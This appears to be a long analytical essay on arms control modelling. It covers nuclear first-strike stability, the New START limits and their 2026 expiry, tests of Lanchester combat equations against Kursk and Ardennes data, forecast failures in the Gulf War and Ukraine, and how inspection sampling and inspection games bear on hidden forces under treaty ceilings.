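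Doubt about who would manage to strike first restrained both sides in the model, because the side that struck second fared so badly. The better-protected side had no incentive to begin a war if it put its chance of striking first below about 60%. This restraint could weaken at low force levels, where the side that struck second fared less badly. Canavan concluded that smaller and less vulnerable forces were not necessarily more stable. But when he halved both sides' weights, w, which no treaty can limit, nearly all the danger disappeared at almost every force level.

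All these calculations assume that leaders compare expected losses. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) argued that analysts usually gave exchange calculations too much prominence. Davis sketched stories in which a leader might plausibly order a first strike, then checked them against psychological research. In most of them, the leader acted from desperation or fatalism, convinced that total war was coming anyway or that the enemy was about to fire. Such a leader may fix on the best or worst case and ignore the expected result that an exchange model calculates.

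Davis still favoured better-protected weapons. He also wanted governments to remind their leaders constantly that even a successful first strike could not save their country. A leader who accepted this would see little difference between 70% and 90% damage, so the index of 0.54 would overstate the temptation to strike first.

### Three nuclear powers

Canavan's 2001 study also covered three countries. Two had about 5,000 warheads each, and the third began with 300 and built up. One large power faced both of the others, which did not fight each other. The balance between the two large powers barely changed, but the small country was in danger. With 300 warheads, it could retaliate with fewer than 100, so the large power facing it had a cost of only about 0.1 for attacking, compared with 0.38 for leaving it alone. (Canavan scales costs so that a weight of 0.6 gives peace a cost of 0.38.) The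 small country then had its own reason to strike first, although the reply would devastate it.

Canavan called this "killing the viper in its nest" and conceded that no strong country had done it. He inferred that real leaders care less about damaging a rival than the model assumed. The weight w had to fall from 0.6 to about 0.1 to remove the incentive. The only historical test available therefore counted against the higher value of w, on which the model's alarming results depended, including those for two countries.

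Including a third country in the calculation can also reverse the advice on missile defences. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) measured the major nuclear powers' incentives to attack first, in every possible coalition. Small or medium-sized American and Russian defences usually reduced stability when only those two countries were counted, but increased it when Britain, France and China were included. A modest defence can weaken an attack by a small arsenal without stopping one by a large arsenal, so the smaller powers had less to gain from striking first, but the American and Russian incentives to do so increased. The favourable result comes from adding up the incentives across all coalitions, so a reader who worries mainly about a war between the two largest powers could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

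Each added country also brings more inputs that nobody can check. Even a deliberately simple model with three armed sides and one unarmed side has sixteen inputs and twelve possible wars.

Recent work mostly concerns the growth of China's arsenal. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, cites more than 300 new Chinese silos for long-range missiles and asks whether a three-sided balance would create new incentives to strike first. Attacking 300 silos with two warheads each would use 600 warheads, almost 40% of the number New START let the United States deploy. The United States would then face Russia with what remained. The silos may therefore make a first strike on China less attractive, even though each one is vulnerable.

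Krepinevich, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, worries more about the days before a war. If three powers with roughly equal but differently built forces all rushed from everyday readiness to high alert, the balance among them could shift considerably in the process. A limit that looked safe with every submarine at sea might be unsafe on the second day of a crisis, if one country had sent out most of its submarines and another had not.

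### The limit of 1,550 warheads

To get a limit from an exchange model, an analyst can choose how many weapons must survive a first strike and work back. Kent, Ochmanek and colleagues (2008), in *Thinking about America's Defense*, include tables of the total number of missiles needed for 300 to survive. With warheads instead of missiles, let R be the number that must survive, s the share safe at sea, and Q the chance that a silo survives. The smallest safe arsenal is

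R/[s + (1 − s) × Q].

If a country needs 500 surviving warheads and Q is 16%, it needs about 1,010 in total when 40% of them are safe at sea, and about 2,050 when only 10% are. A limit of 1,550 would be more than enough in the first case and too low in the second.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side to deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists (2010), citing White House figures, put the warhead limit 74% below the 6,000 allowed by the 1991 START treaty and 30% below the 2,200 allowed by a 2002 agreement. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so real arsenals could exceed 1,550. It also limited each side to 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this limit was meant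 to prevent breakout. The same concern arises with AI systems that are built but not in use.

American officials have described the analysis behind these limits only in general terms. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, the military command for nuclear forces, told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2010 that the government had consulted his command closely during the negotiations (Chilton, 2010). Also in 2010, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted James Miller, a senior Defense Department official, as saying that the department had done "extensive analysis" of possible forces and found that a range of them would meet Strategic Command's requirements.

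If a range of forces was acceptable, the analysis alone cannot have singled out 1,550. Other aims also affected the choice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Miller as saying that the Pentagon's review had looked for room under the launcher limits for missiles with conventional warheads. It also quotes one of Chilton's successors, General Robert Kehler, as saying that "many factors go into the number", including national objectives, the tasks assigned to the military and the nature of the threat. These statements show that the Pentagon checked whether its forces could do their job under the treaty, but not that an exchange model or a stability index produced the figure.

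The limit also covered only part of each arsenal. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), Russia had about ten times as many shorter-range nuclear weapons as the United States and rejected later American proposals to include them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* recounts that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the warhead limits, and that in September 2025 he offered to keep them for another year if the United States did the same. Washington had not replied when the treaty ended. On the day it expired, Donald Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The two countries also lost the system through which they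 had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

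Washington wants China in any new treaty, but China has long refused to join three-way reduction talks. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Equal percentage cuts would preserve a ratio of about 8 to 1, so Beijing would have little reason to agree. Equal ceilings near the New START level would let China build up but not the other two, and the United States would then face two rivals with twice as many warheads combined. If each of the three insists on matching the other two combined, no set of ceilings can satisfy them all.

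## How combat models compare with real wars

Nobody can check a model of nuclear exchange against a real one. Conventional wars have left plenty of evidence, yet analysts have rarely used it to test their models. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) mentions a check of one US Army campaign model against the Ardennes battle of 1944–45, and calls it one of the few real validations outside the institute's own work. (The institute carries on the work of Trevor Dupuy, a military historian who built combat models.)

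### Lanchester's laws at Kursk and in the Ardennes

Researchers have tested simple equations more thoroughly. They have daily figures for both sides' strength and losses in the Ardennes and at Kursk, where Germany attacked the Soviet army in July 1943. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, fitted three laws to 14 days of the Kursk data. All three are versions of one formula:

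daily losses = c × E^p × F^q.

E is the enemy's strength, F is the side's own strength, and c is a constant for each side. In Lanchester's square law p is 1 and q is 0, so losses depend only on the enemy's strength. In his linear law both are 1. In the logarithmic law, which later analysts added, p is 0 and q is 1, so losses depend only on a side's own strength. Dinges calculated a single figure for strength by counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40.

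For each law, Dinges looked for the constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the real ones. The table gives the fit as R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than assuming that each side had its average losses every day.

| Units counted | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Units in contact with the enemy | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
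| Units actually fighting | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A treaty ceiling covers everything a side holds, so the first row matters most for setting limits. The laws explain almost nothing in that row. Total German strength varied by only about 4% over the 14 days, while Soviet losses, on the same scale, ranged from about 2,000 to 28,000 a day. The laws fit better for the units that were fighting, but nobody setting a limit in peacetime can know how many units will fight on a given day.

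Even the better fits give different thresholds. In the square-law fit to the fighting units, a German unit was about 1.6 times as effective as a Soviet one, so the Germans could have withstood a force √1.6, or 1.26, times their own. In the linear-law fit, a German unit was 2.6 times as effective, so they could have withstood a force 2.6 times their own. If Germany had 5,000 units, the safe Soviet ceiling would be about 6,300 under the square law and 13,000 under the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, no ceiling on Soviet forces would have reduced German losses.

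The constants also changed from battle to battle. When Dinges fitted the linear law to all combat units at Kursk, the Germans came out about 2.5 times as effective as their opponents. In Jerome Bracken's earlier fit to the Ardennes, they came out 0.8 times as effective. The Germans faced different opponents in the two battles, but a planner in 1943 could not have used the Kursk figure to predict the one for the Ardennes.

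Letting p and q take any value produces absurd results. The best fit to all combat units at Kursk has p = 5.7 and q = 1.25, while the best fit to the Ardennes has p = 1.4 and q = −2.6. Taken literally, facing twice as many enemies would have multiplied a side's losses by 52 at Kursk and by 2.6 in the Ardennes. Doubling its own force would have more than doubled its losses at Kursk but cut them by five-sixths in the Ardennes. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the formula fit about equally well, and that none of the three basic laws fits particularly well or consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) had already rejected both of Lanchester's own laws for the Ardennes.

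A threshold above 1 assumes that defending is an advantage, and the fits give little support for that either. Bracken allowed for a benefit to whichever side was attacking, and found that attackers in the Ardennes inflicted 25% more losses than they otherwise would have. Dinges applied the same method to all combat units at Kursk and found no advantage for either attacker or defender. Commanders try to attack where the enemy is weak, which could hide a benefit from defending, so an analyst cannot estimate the defender's advantage directly from battle records.

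Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found a more basic problem with the square law, which predicts that a side will suffer a smaller share of the losses as its relative numbers grow. At Kursk, the Soviets suffered a larger share of the losses on days when they had a larger share of the troops. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavy fighting, so expected losses also affect troop numbers. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

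Soviet losses closely followed the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used multiplied by the number of Soviet troops. For most of the battle, however, the amount of ammunition used was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so a limit on soldiers might do little to limit the fire they produce.

The kind of fighting mattered more than the choice of law. Pincombe and colleagues report that when researchers split Kursk into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, all three laws reached an R² of about 0.8. But a method that ignored force levels and used the average losses in each phase also reached about 0.8.

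The battle data also can't settle how much one weapon should count relative to another, so they would not give negotiators agreed weights for equalizing weapon scores. Dinges used a computer to search for the weights that gave the best fit. For all combat units, those weights made one artillery piece worth 615 tanks. For units in contact, they made one tank worth more than eight artillery pieces. For the fighting units, counting every soldier and weapon as 1 gave the best fit of all, with an R² of 0.62 for the linear law.

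### The dispute over the 3-to-1 rule

The best-known argument over force ratios in the 1980s was about the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the rule to argue that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Central Europe. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Epstein, who preferred models that follow a battle over time, used Dupuy's historical data against the rule. Mearsheimer questioned the data, Dupuy defended them in 1989, and the editors of the journal *International Security* then ended the exchange.

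Part of the disagreement is about whether the rule applies to the point of attack, as Mearsheimer used it, or to a whole theatre, as others have. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, showed that if an attacker needs 3 to 1 in each sector to break even, it typically needs only about 1.5 to 1 across the theatre, because it can concentrate its forces. A treaty that allowed 3 to 1 across the theatre would then be far too lenient.

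The Dupuy Institute also found three incompatible versions of the rule for losses. At 3 to 1, the attacker is supposed to lose three times as many troops as the defender, the same number, or a third as many. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of nine.

The historical record shows that attackers often win without a 3 to 1 advantage. The table gives results for attackers who were outnumbered.

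| Battles | Attacker's strength relative to defender's | Cases | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 13 | 54% |
| Second World War | 0.25 to 0.49 | 9 | 22% |
| Second World War | 0.50 to 0.98 | 50 | 30% |

The first row comes from The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), and the others from its collection of 576 Second World War engagements. The institute knows of no historical evidence for the US Army's version of the rule, which gives a defender about an even chance against an attacker with three times its strength. These percentages probably make attacking look easier than it is, because an outnumbered general usually attacks only with some other reason to expect success. A government choosing a limit has to consider such generals.

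Outnumbering the enemy helps to some extent. In The Dupuy Institute's database of division-level battles (2019), 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991 show "a very clear pattern" between force ratios and results. But Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper for the Pentagon, wrote that battle outcomes had historically been unrelated to the raw force ratio. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, suggests how both findings could be partly right. The force ratio is a valid guide to the outcome if the analyst groups battles by campaign. The same armies meet repeatedly within a campaign, so differences in skill and equipment stay roughly constant. When an analyst mixes campaigns, those differences vary and can hide the effect of numbers.

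Davis and Blumenthal similarly concluded that the data make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation and training, so the ratio that matters is the ratio of effective forces. But analysts may not know some of these values until the war is over, so the models are better at explaining battles than predicting them.

### Forecasts for the Gulf War and Ukraine

The 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait was a rare chance to compare forecasts with a large modern war. Shortly before it began, Epstein forecast about 3,300 to 16,000 American casualties, including 1,000 to 4,000 deaths. Iraqi forces killed or wounded about 600 Americans, of whom fewer than 150 died. Even the low end of the casualty forecast was more than five times too high. Dupuy also published a forecast, and The Dupuy Institute cites it and later forecasts for Bosnia and the insurgency in Iraq as public tests of his theories.

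In November 1990, when Washington was considering a ground offensive, many models could not represent one. Davis and Blumenthal recall that most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive, and few analysts could explain what a successful attack would require.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle later examined why American losses were so low, partly by rerunning one tank battle in a simulation with different assumptions. He argued that American technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and posting too few lookouts. American losses in the simulation rose sharply when the Iraqis used better tactics or the Americans had less advanced equipment. Biddle calls the way an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment". According to The Dupuy Institute's summary of his argument, modellers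 tend to hold it constant or leave it out because they think they cannot measure it. Biddle also concedes that predictions based on force employment have a poor record, so adding it to a model is not enough to make the forecasts reliable.

Forecasts for Ukraine erred in the other direction. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers killed. Russia never took the city and had withdrawn from the area by early April. NATO estimated that 7,000 to 15,000 Russian soldiers died in the first month.

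Milley's estimate was a military judgement rather than a combat model's published result, but it depended on factors that are also hard to model. That March, Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had wrongly questioned Ukraine's will to fight. Russia's leaders had also expected little resistance, so they sent columns towards Kyiv without the preparation and supplies for a long battle. An analyst who counted battalions and assumed competent commanders would use them well would have missed this.

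The Washington Post reported that American, British and Ukrainian officers planned Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive with a series of war games. In the games, Ukrainian troops could at best reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. In the real offensive, they had advanced 17 kilometres after five months. Valerii Zaluzhny, Ukraine's commander, told The Economist that by NATO's textbooks and his own side's calculations, four months should have been enough to reach Crimea. He blamed much of the failure on drones and sensors, which let each side see what the other was doing. The older formulas for massing forces against one sector assume that the attacker can do so before the defender responds.

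Attackers did much better than expected in 1991 and much worse in 2022 and 2023, so an analyst cannot correct the forecasts by moving them all in one direction. Overestimating the attacker when setting a treaty ceiling costs money and makes agreement harder, but underestimating the attacker is more dangerous because it may leave a country unable to defend itself. If negotiators want a limit that would still protect a country after an error like that of 1991, they must allow for an enemy far more effective than the model predicts.

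### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal thought that the way the Pentagon built and used its models contributed to such failures. Neither was hostile to modelling. Davis had led the RAND work on deep force cuts in Europe, and Blumenthal was a consultant to one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. They complained of "minimal empiricism", meaning that the Pentagon spent heavily on data about who had which weapons but very little on checking what happens when the weapons are used.

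Detailed models often predicted losses far higher than any army had ever suffered. Officers came to believe from war games that an attack must fail without a large numerical advantage, because the games understated the effects of surprise and fast movement. For years NATO also thought Soviet reservists could join an assault sooner than they really could, partly because its models did not distinguish the training needed for attack from the training needed for defence. This error is directly relevant to any arms limit that depends on how fast each side can mobilise.

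Davis and Blumenthal also criticised the advice on how far NATO could cut. In early 1989 analysts gave officials widely differing estimates of the operational minimum and did not at first mention that they were uncertain or that they disagreed with each other.

The complaint dates back to at least 1975, when John Stockfisch urged in a RAND study that researchers move from building models to collecting evidence (quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle*, 2017). A later paper, *Combat Modeling Issues* by Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, found that arguments over modelling had still not converged and were too often about labels.

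Organisations also had weak standards for accepting a model. Davis and Blumenthal report that they commonly required a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster. If the old model was wrong, any new model that met this requirement would be wrong too.

Das, Sati and Gupta (2026) show how a simple model can agree with a detailed one without either being tested against a real battle, in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, which first appeared in 2007. They simulated a clash in open desert between a squadron of tanks and a smaller force of tanks, armoured vehicles and infantry. The simulation calculated who could see whom, who fired, and whether each shot hit and destroyed its target. They ran it 500 times and fitted a version of Lanchester's equations to the results.

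| Average losses | Detailed simulation | Fitted equations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8.06 | 7.23 |
| Defender | 3.13 | 3.09 |

Das and colleagues conclude that the two methods do not differ significantly. For the attacker's losses, that conclusion depends on their strict 1% significance threshold. If the two methods agreed on average, a gap this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the difference would be significant at the more usual 5% threshold.

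Even perfect agreement between the equations and a simulation would be weak evidence about real war. Das and colleagues used simulated data because real combat data are hard to get, and they set the probability that a hit destroys its target at between 80% and 100%. If the true figure were 40%, the simulation would exaggerate losses, and the equations would reproduce the exaggeration. The same caution applies to the agreement between RAND's simulations of Central Europe and its hand calculation of the operational minimum.

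### Ranking options without predicting the outcome

Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to keep using models, but as tools for exploring a problem and recording what people know and do not know about it, rather than as "answer machines". A model can be useful for this even if its forecasts are poor. RAND's runs at 18 divisions a side, for example, may have put the danger point in the wrong place, but they drew attention to how much a thin defence depends on early warning and mobile reserves. A government can act on that without believing that the front would collapse on a particular day.

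A model may also rank options correctly even when it gets every outcome wrong. If it exaggerates losses by the same factor under two proposed treaties, it will still show which treaty leads to lower losses. Kelley used a model this way to compare the rival proposals for aircraft.

Errors in a combat model can affect some options more than others. Davis and Blumenthal point out that light infantry divisions always do badly in studies based on weapon scores, because the scores leave out the forests, towns and hills where such troops are most useful. They also describe a dispute among officers over whether the A-10, an American ground-attack aircraft, should be the first plane cut or the last. Theatre simulations could not settle the dispute, because most or all of the models left out important effects of air power, and different models left out different ones. A ranking of options deserves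 trust only if it stays the same when analysts change the assumptions that favour one option over another.

Some arms control decisions only require ranking the options. Negotiators can use a ranking to choose between equal percentage cuts and a common ceiling, or to decide whether to restrict tanks before aircraft. They can also compare a modest cut with the existing balance. If the cut leaves the defender better off under every plausible assumption about skill, warning and terrain, the defender can accept it without knowing the exact force ratio at which an attack would succeed.

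To decide where to set a ceiling with the formula A = r × D, negotiators need a lower bound on r that they can trust and the smallest D at which the defence still works. A ranking of the options they have tried provides neither. They also cannot assume that a pattern will continue, since RAND's simulations showed a sudden collapse at 18 divisions.

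## How hidden forces and imperfect inspection change a limit

A treaty can set the number of tanks each side declares, but the outcome of a war depends on how many tanks each side really has and how well it uses them. Some assumptions behind a limit are therefore much easier to check than others.

Declared equipment is the easiest to check. If a country lists its bases and the tanks at each one, inspectors can compare the list with what they find. Woolf's report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), describes how a treaty's wording can help them. For example, a treaty may require a country to keep all the weapons covered by the limits at named sites. A single tank anywhere else is then a violation, even if nobody knows how many tanks the country has.

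Inspectors can only partly observe readiness and stored stocks. They can count a reserve unit's permanent staff, but they cannot establish how soon the unit could fight. They can use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has opened a storage site, as international nuclear inspectors have done since the 1970s, but they still have to estimate how quickly the owner could use the contents.

Inspectors cannot directly check undeclared stocks, the skill of troops or a government's intentions, yet these can matter more than anything on the declared list. In Canavan's nuclear calculations, each side's aims and its chance of striking first mattered more than the details of its forces, though nobody could observe either directly. An undeclared stock is at least a quantity, so negotiators can calculate how large it would have to be to change the result of a war.

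### A hidden force under equal ceilings

Suppose two sides accept the same ceiling L, and one of them secretly keeps an extra force h. This has the same effect as reinforcements from outside the treaty area, so the earlier formula also gives the lowest safe ceiling, with r again as the stability threshold:

L ≥ h/(r − 1).

If r is 1.5 and the rival could hide 1,000 tanks, each side needs a ceiling of at least 2,000.

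| Hidden tanks | Lowest safe ceiling if r is 2.0 | If r is 1.5 | If r is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Tripling the hidden force triples the ceiling. An error in r matters more the closer r is to 1, because the formula divides by r − 1. With 1,000 hidden tanks, lowering r from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the safe ceiling only from 1,000 to about 1,100, but lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the ceiling from 5,000 to 10,000. If r is 1, no ceiling is high enough. This is a serious problem for the method, since expert estimates of r for Central Europe went as low as 1.2 and the battle data from Kursk and the Ardennes did not clearly show that r exceeds 1.

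The formula treats a hidden tank as equal to a declared one, but a hidden one is probably worth less because crews cannot openly train with it. Hiding a nuclear warhead reduces its value much less, so the same allowance is more worrying in a nuclear treaty.

Deeper cuts need better inspection because the defence can survive a hidden force of at most (r − 1) × L. When r is 1.5, it can survive 5,000 hidden tanks under a ceiling of 10,000 but only 250 under a ceiling of 500. Inspectors must then find a much smaller hidden stock in a country of the same size.

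Deeper cuts also give a cheater more weapons to hide. Suppose each side starts with 10,000 tanks and r is 1.5. If the ceiling is 8,000 and one side scraps nothing, its advantage is only 1.25 to 1 and its attack fails. Any ceiling above about 6,700 is safe against a rival that keeps every tank it promised to destroy. But with a ceiling of 2,000, a rival reaches the threshold by hiding 1,000 of the 8,000 tanks it should have scrapped. The two sides could therefore make the first third of the cut with very little inspection, if the starting figures were right.

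*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. If a country knows how to build them, a limit of 100 can be monitored less closely than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons would shift the balance of power much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

### What a sample of sites can show

Inspectors can seldom visit every declared site, so they visit a sample. Suppose a country declares 1,000 sites and 10 of them hold forbidden weapons. If inspectors choose 100 sites at random, the chance that they miss all 10 is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so they find at least one violation about 65% of the time. To raise that to 95%, they would have to visit about 260 sites.

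A cheater can lower these odds. If it moves all the forbidden weapons to a single site, 100 inspections have only a 10% chance of finding them. If it leaves them at 10 sites but declares 1,000 extra empty sites, the chance falls from 65% to 40%. In the RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that a country might tamper in this way with the population from which inspectors draw their sample.

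Even if inspectors visited all 1,000 declared sites, they could not find a weapon at an undeclared one. They would need other evidence, such as satellite photographs or a defector's testimony, and the right to visit places not on the list. American officials were aware of this kind of weakness by 1946. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a US report from that year which concluded that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy as they liked.

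Sampling was also at issue in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven. If 10 of 100 suspicious tremors in a year were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 53% chance. Seismology could not determine which chance was good enough, and Daley describes both quotas as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

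### Detecting a violation and deterring one

A 65% chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. Researchers study this with inspection games. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define these as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation it may want to break. The models assume that a cheater plans its violation around the inspector's likely behaviour.

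Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple case. Let g be what a state gains from cheating undetected, c what it loses if caught, and q the chance of detection. It gets nothing extra for complying, and expects (1 − q) × g − q × c from cheating. It therefore complies if

q > g/(g + c).

A 65% chance of detection deters any violation whose gain is less than about 1.9 times the penalty. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance of detection must be above 90% to deter it. Deep cuts make deterrence harder because a hidden force of a given size gives a larger advantage when declared forces are small. If the violation is large enough to win a war, the victim may be unable to impose any penalty.

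False alarms make compliance less attractive, because a state may be accused even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose a false accusation does harm f to the state and occurs with probability α. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must then exceed (g + α × f)/(g + c). If g and c are both 1, f is 0.5 and α is 20%, the required chance rises from 50% to 55%. Inspectors who are confident that a state is complying can also avoid embarrassing false alarms by checking less, which gives the state a reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can prevent this by credibly announcing its inspection plan.

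The timing of inspections matters too. Dresher studied an inspector who has only a few inspections to use over many periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a later version of the game in which the inspected state can count the visits. Suppose a treaty lasts two years and allows one inspection, and a state caught cheating loses as much as it would have gained if undetected. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first year with a probability of one-third, rather than one-half, because an early inspection leaves the state free to cheat in the second year. The state then expects one-third of the gain from undetected cheating, whether it cheats at once or waits to see if the inspector uses the inspection in the first year.

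The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that the inspector does better by committing publicly to such a random schedule, for example through a lottery that both sides can check. The state then acts legally as long as any inspections remain and cheats once none are left, as von Stengel explains. In the two-year example, this still leads to an undetected violation one time in three. A treaty with a fixed quota of visits is therefore weakest after the last visit.

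Researchers can hardly test these models on arms treaties, since successful cheating may leave no record. Avenhaus applied one to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Inspectors checked tickets about as often as the model recommended, but the fines covered only half the cost of the inspectors, not all of it as the model predicted. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. A government that must admit foreign inspectors at its own airports has much more warning than fare dodgers do.

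### Violations that matter, found in time

Governments do not need to catch every breach. Woolf reports that the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the country was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the outcome of a war or crisis before the other side can respond.

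Under equal ceilings, a hidden force is significant if it exceeds (r − 1) × L. With r at 1.5 and a ceiling of 6,000 tanks, 50 undeclared tanks would break the treaty without endangering the defence, but more than 3,000 would let an attack succeed. This threshold depends on the same uncertain r as the ceiling, and would fall to 1,200 tanks if r were 1.2.

The ceiling also affects how much time the other side has to respond. Suppose the ceiling is 2,000 tanks, r is 1.5, and one side secretly builds 50 tanks a month. It reaches the danger point of 1,000 secret tanks after 20 months. If the other side needs 12 months to build up its own forces, its inspectors have eight months to discover the violation and persuade their government to act. With a ceiling of 1,000, the danger point is 500 secret tanks, which takes 10 months to reach. The response would then come too late even if inspectors found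 the first tank on the day it was built.

Avenhaus also analysed how inspections during the year can shorten the delay before detection. In the model, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation, and the gain from cheating grows with the time it goes undetected. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty must exceed the gain from a full year of cheating to deter it. One reliable inspection at midyear halves the required penalty. If the inspector instead picks the date at random and the state cannot tell whether the visit has already happened, the required penalty falls further, to about 37% of the full year's gain. These figures assume that inspections never raise false alarms or miss violations.

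Even after detecting a violation, a government may respond late. Woolf describes deciding that a violation has occurred as essentially political, because the treaty's wording may be unclear and the evidence incomplete. A government may take months to decide, and must then choose a response. Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise concerns early and, where possible, in private, since public accusations can make positions harder to change. Private talks may make a settlement easier, but they can also give a determined cheater more time.

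### When openness endangers the inspected side

A government could in principle solve the problem of hidden forces by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to this because inspections also reveal information unrelated to the treaty. For example, an inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while the other tries to find out. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be close enough that secret arming isn't worth the risk, but not so revealing that the monitoring side would do better to use what it has learned and attack. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow. In an appendix, they find that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

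If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a side was complying, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the model, each side either arms or does not, so the model does not produce a numerical ceiling.

The force-limit formula shows how more inspection could raise the lowest safe ceiling. Suppose r is 1.5 and inspectors could miss 1,000 tanks, so the lowest safe ceiling is 2,000. Closer inspection reduces the number they could miss to 500. But it also reveals the defender's positions and reserves, and the better-informed attacker can win at 1.2 to 1, so the lowest safe ceiling rises to 2,500.

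Coe and Vaynman compare their theory with three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had become. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

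In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead allowed intrusive but restricted visits. At one missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The negotiators knew that some violations might escape detection, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

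Iraq is the most disputed case. After the 1991 war, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against Saddam, so he had good reason to fear the visits. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

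Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a strong claim, because Washington also wanted a new government in Baghdad. The wider evidence is suggestive, since the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they studied only three settings, and it is hard to judge how dangerous inspections seemed to each government without being influenced by whether it signed an agreement.

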